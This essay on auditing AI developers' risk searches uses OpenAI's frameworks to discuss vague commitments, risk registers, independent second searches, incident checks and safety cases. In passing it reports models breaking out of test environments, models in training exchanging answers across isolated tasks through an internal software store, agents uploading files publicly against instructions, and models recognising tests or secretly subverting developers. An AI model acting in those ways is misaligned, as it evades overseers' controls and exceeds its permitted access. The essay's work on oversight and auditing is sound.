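An auditor can show that a list of risks is incomplete by finding one that is missing, but can't prove that the list is complete, because the next check might find another. This is true in any industry, including nuclear power. It would be unfair to fail an AI developer merely because it can't prove that its list is complete, but fair to fail it for omitting a risk that was in the news.

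An audit report should answer the questions separately. Otherwise, a reader may take the finding that the developer followed its process, which an auditor can establish quite firmly, as evidence that no serious risk is missing. Separate answers would also make it easier to see why two auditors disagree. When outside raters gave the same safety frameworks very different scores, the differences took a lot of explaining.

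### Rewriting a "holistic" promise

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to judge whether a capability could cause severe harm "through a holistic risk assessment process". The process draws on internal research and, "where appropriate", on feedback from outsiders. If OpenAI decides that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide to monitor it". The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 repeats the promise of a holistic process almost unchanged.

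An auditor would struggle to find evidence that OpenAI had broken this promise. If one employee had done the whole assessment in an hour, OpenAI could say that the employee had looked at everything together, which is roughly what "holistic" means. If no outsider took part, OpenAI could say that outside involvement hadn't been appropriate. If a biologist had warned about a risk and OpenAI had left it off the list, OpenAI could point to the word "may". Even a serious incident that matched nothing on the list wouldn't contradict the promise, because OpenAI never said what the process would find. The auditor would have to prove that OpenAI had assessed nothing at all, and OpenAI could rebut that with the minutes of any meeting about risk.

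None of this suggests that OpenAI's actual process is bad. It may be excellent, but the sentence would be equally true if it were terrible. A version that evidence could contradict might look like this:

> Before each major release, and at least every six months, OpenAI will search for ways its most capable model could cause severe harm. At least two outside specialists in fields OpenAI names in advance will take part. The team will use a written technique and explain why it suits the model. It will check the results against every serious incident an AI developer has disclosed in the past two years. OpenAI will record every risk anyone proposes and, within 30 days, publish its reason for each one it leaves out.

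| Promise | Evidence that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| A search before each major release | A release date earlier than the date of the search |
| Two outside specialists in named fields | An attendance list that contains only employees |
| A written technique, with an explanation | No worksheets, or no reason for the choice |
| A check against disclosed incidents | A disclosed break-in that the team never discussed |
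| A record of every proposal | An email that proposes a risk missing from the record |
| Published reasons within 30 days | A rejected risk with no published reason on day 31 |

OpenAI would still choose the technique, the specialists and the risks. It would probably want to withhold details that could help an attacker, and it could let the auditor read those in private. The new wording would also allow a lazy search, since two mediocre specialists would satisfy it. But the auditor could now say firmly whether OpenAI had followed its process, and the worksheets and rejected proposals would help her judge the method and look for missing risks.

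Judgement is less of an obstacle to an audit when the developer has first committed to something definite. OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but there it sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached it. If a model passed the score and OpenAI concluded it was still below the threshold, an auditor would see the discrepancy and could ask for the reasons. OpenAI's judgement can also be stricter than the tests. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out.

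### The case against prescribing a method now

A regulator could respond to vague promises by requiring every developer to use the same technique. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the best-developed argument against settling such rules too early in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core, and with medicines, where they assess effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. AI developers face a much broader and vaguer set of risks.

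He uses chemical and biological weapons as an example. A proper assessment would have to establish which parts of making a weapon AI can help with, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and by how much. It would also need a way to tell which models can give that help, and measures to stop people from getting it or stealing the model. When he wrote, there were no such models to study, no past incidents and no statistics. Good answers might not come until dangerous models already existed, and a mature discipline could take decades to develop.

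Karnofsky proposes that companies develop risk management as they develop their products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong, and improving it. Some people would instead delay AI development until risk management is ready, and others would delay regulation, but he finds both options unattractive because the wait could be long. Under his approach, early frameworks will be vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics should worry less about that and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually answer them.

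This is a strong argument against making one technique compulsory. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find no stable scientific consensus in their 2026 survey of open problems, and they describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier models. A regulator that chose a technique in 2024 might well have picked one focused on what people ask chatbots, then spent two years updating it to cover agents that break into other companies' computers.

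Karnofsky's argument is much weaker as a defence of undisclosed methods. Companies can only learn from an early version if they record what they tried. His own tests also need records, and an auditor could apply these tests fairly easily by checking when the framework was revised and whether a question from last year's list now has an answer. Counting revisions isn't enough, though, because a developer can revise a framework to remove a promise.

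Another difficulty is that releasing a framework early and revising it works only if the next version arrives before the model that needs it. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI was learning from experience, but the document that outsiders could check was out of date.

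The evidence has also improved since 2024. Developers now have real incidents in which models attacked computers. The claim that there are no past incidents is therefore no longer true of cyberattack or loss of control, though it is still largely true of biological weapons. A regulator could reasonably ask for more detailed methods in the areas where developers now have incidents to learn from.

Another danger of a fixed method is that a completed checklist looks like a completed search. If a developer ticks all 40 boxes on a form, managers may stop worrying about risks that have no box, and an auditor may find it awkward to raise one. The Dutch chemical consultants who kept their software's default values had a similar problem.

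People can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argues in his resignation essay that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about culture. Thezvi, who quotes the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, goes further, arguing that determined people can game any set of rules and that rules won't help without a strong safety culture. Probably no procedure can make careless people careful. But an auditor can't easily test a culture, and a company with a bad one has every reason to claim that it follows the spirit of the rules. Specific requirements at least force it to leave evidence.

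Free choice of method hasn't produced much thorough work so far either. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Organisations could make such a list using any of several techniques, so a regulator could require a systematic list without choosing the technique.

### Requiring a record and reasons

A rule could leave the developer free to choose its method and still make the choice easy to examine. The simplest addition is a risk register that records how the developer found each risk as well as the risk itself. An entry written before the break-ins of 2026 might have looked like this:

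| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model under test attacks a computer outside the test environment |
| Who proposed it, and how | A security engineer, in a what-if session on 3 March |
| Assumptions | The network blocks all outside connections |
| Decision | Leave off the main list |
| Reason | The team considers the network block sufficient |
| What would reopen it | A failed check of the network block |

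The reason given in this entry was wrong for the test environments that failed, but an auditor could have found that out by asking when anyone had last checked the block. If the developer had listed only "cyberattack", the auditor would not have known to ask about the block. An auditor could also tell from the register if the developer had copied the entries in an afternoon, because they would all have the same source and date.

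A developer could fill in the register just before the audit and invent the history. To guard against this, it could keep the register in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines for training recommend this for transcripts of what AI agents do, according to The Indian Express.

The developer should also have to justify its technique. STPA would suit a question about how a test environment could fail, but it would be a strange choice for working out what a terrorist group could do with laboratory advice. An auditor needs to know what each technique can do, but she doesn't have to decide which is best to reject a reason that makes no sense. In their 2025 memo, Ziosi and colleagues also want developers to explain how their search for risks deals with uncertainty and to replace the phrase "where appropriate" with clear triggers for bringing in outside experts.

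### Explaining what is missing

ISO/IEC 42001 already requires organisations to explain why they leave out controls. A standard could do the same for risks by having an independent body keep a reference list and requiring each developer to include each risk or explain why it doesn't apply. The copied list would then fail unless the two employees had included or explained every remaining entry, and others could dispute a claim that a risk was "not relevant to our model".

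The European code's four compulsory risks are a short version of such a list. A longer one could include sandbagging, models that undermine their own safeguards, and models that carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, since OpenAI already lists all three as Research Categories. The list would need frequent updates, and developers might treat it as all they have to consider. Requiring developers to add their own risks would help a little, but they could comply by adding trivial ones.

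It also matters who keeps the reference list. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Auditors need shared definitions to judge the same evidence in the same way. But if the companies controlled the reference list, they could omit a risk from it, and no developer would then have to explain leaving that risk off its own list.

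### A second team

To test whether a list is complete, the developer could ask a second team to search without seeing the first team's results. Comparing the two lists would show what each team missed that the other found. It would also allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose the first team finds 20 risks, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the risks, there are 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 different risks between them, so about two are still missing. If only five risks were on both lists, the first team would have found a third of the second team's risks. The estimated total would be 60, and the teams would have found 30 of them, so about 30 would be missing.

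The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Two teams of virologists would probably find the same biological risks and miss the same cyber risks, so their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would be far too low. Someone also has to decide whether "model copies itself" and "model escapes" are the same risk. A small overlap is strong evidence that at least one search was poor or that the teams understood the task differently, whereas a large overlap may only show that the teams think alike. In the ASSURANCE exercise, all seven teams found the most important hazards of an ammonia plant, but they had decades of ammonia accidents to draw on.

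OpenAI has begun something related. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It has stated in advance the four claims it will test:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
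- Demanding tests and red-teaming don't produce it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could contradict each of these claims. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes something it learned only from talking to staff, and it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses. These are good terms for an outside assessor. But Apollo is examining one kind of risk that OpenAI already knew about, so its work doesn't replace a second search for risks that are missing from the list.

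### Checks against past incidents

An auditor can also check whether real incidents were listed in the register as it stood the day before each one happened. OpenAI has made this easier by disclosing more incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, models in training used an internal software store as a message board and exchanged answers between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate. In another case, agents uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could fetch it, although they had been told to use only local files.

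If the register had no entry for models that communicate across isolated tasks, the auditor could ask whether the developer added one and whether it changed how it searches for risks. A developer that adds the entry but keeps searching the same way will probably miss the next unexpected risk too.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can report a suspected incident. The company discloses simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though more complicated cases can take longer. An auditor can easily check whether the company met these deadlines, but would find it harder to tell whether staff had reported every suspected incident. A developer with a short list of incidents may just have been less observant than its competitors.

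Incidents can only test a method against things that have already gone wrong. An auditor shouldn't wait for a pandemic to find out whether a developer searched well for biological risks, and so has to rely more on the other checks for those risks.

### What a safety case adds

A developer can list 30 risks in a risk register without claiming that the list includes every important one. A safety case goes further because the developer has to argue that the system is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but the practice is much newer in AI. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers have begun to explore documents inspired by safety cases.

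A simple safety case for training a model might rest on three claims:

- The model can't reach the internet during training.
- If it does, monitors will stop it before it causes serious harm.
- It has no other way to cause serious harm.

A developer can support the claim about the internet with tests. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models continually try to get online, escape their environment or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. Developers can test monitoring in a similar way. The last claim depends on how well the developer searched for hazards, and one overlooked route is enough to make it false. If the model writes training data for its successor, it could pass on bad behaviour without going online.

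With an ordinary list of risks, an auditor has to show that one is missing. A safety case lets her ask why the developer believes there are no others. If the only answer is that two people spent an afternoon on it and couldn't think of any more, she could reject the argument without knowing which risk they had missed.

Safety cases have their own problems. The developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed, so the developer may collect supporting evidence and stop looking for evidence against it. A long document with a neat diagram can be persuasive even if one of its claims is little more than a guess. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, which leaves that decision to whoever reviews the case.

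### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published at the end of September 2026, cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, The Indian Express reported. The technical part deals with training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

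The rules about people are more unusual. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace everything it used a misaligned model for, such as producing data or grading other models, which would help with the route through training data.

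thezvi lists further headings, including dissents, audits and the completeness of residual risk. The dissents take the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. That is a sensible way to look for missing risks, and it should leave a record that an auditor can read. The blog welcomes the guidelines but worries about their habit of listing dangers one by one, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

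An auditor could already check much of this by looking for the signatures, testing the automatic pause and asking whether anyone had ever used a veto. But none of the three accounts mentions a maximum acceptable risk or an outsider who can reject a safety case. Everyone with a reported veto works for the company that wants to train the model. Two managers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

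OpenAI later proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing shared capability thresholds, but this proposal has a similar gap. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce the thresholds or what role governments might play. Until those questions are settled, a developer could write a one-page safety case, approve it itself and continue training.
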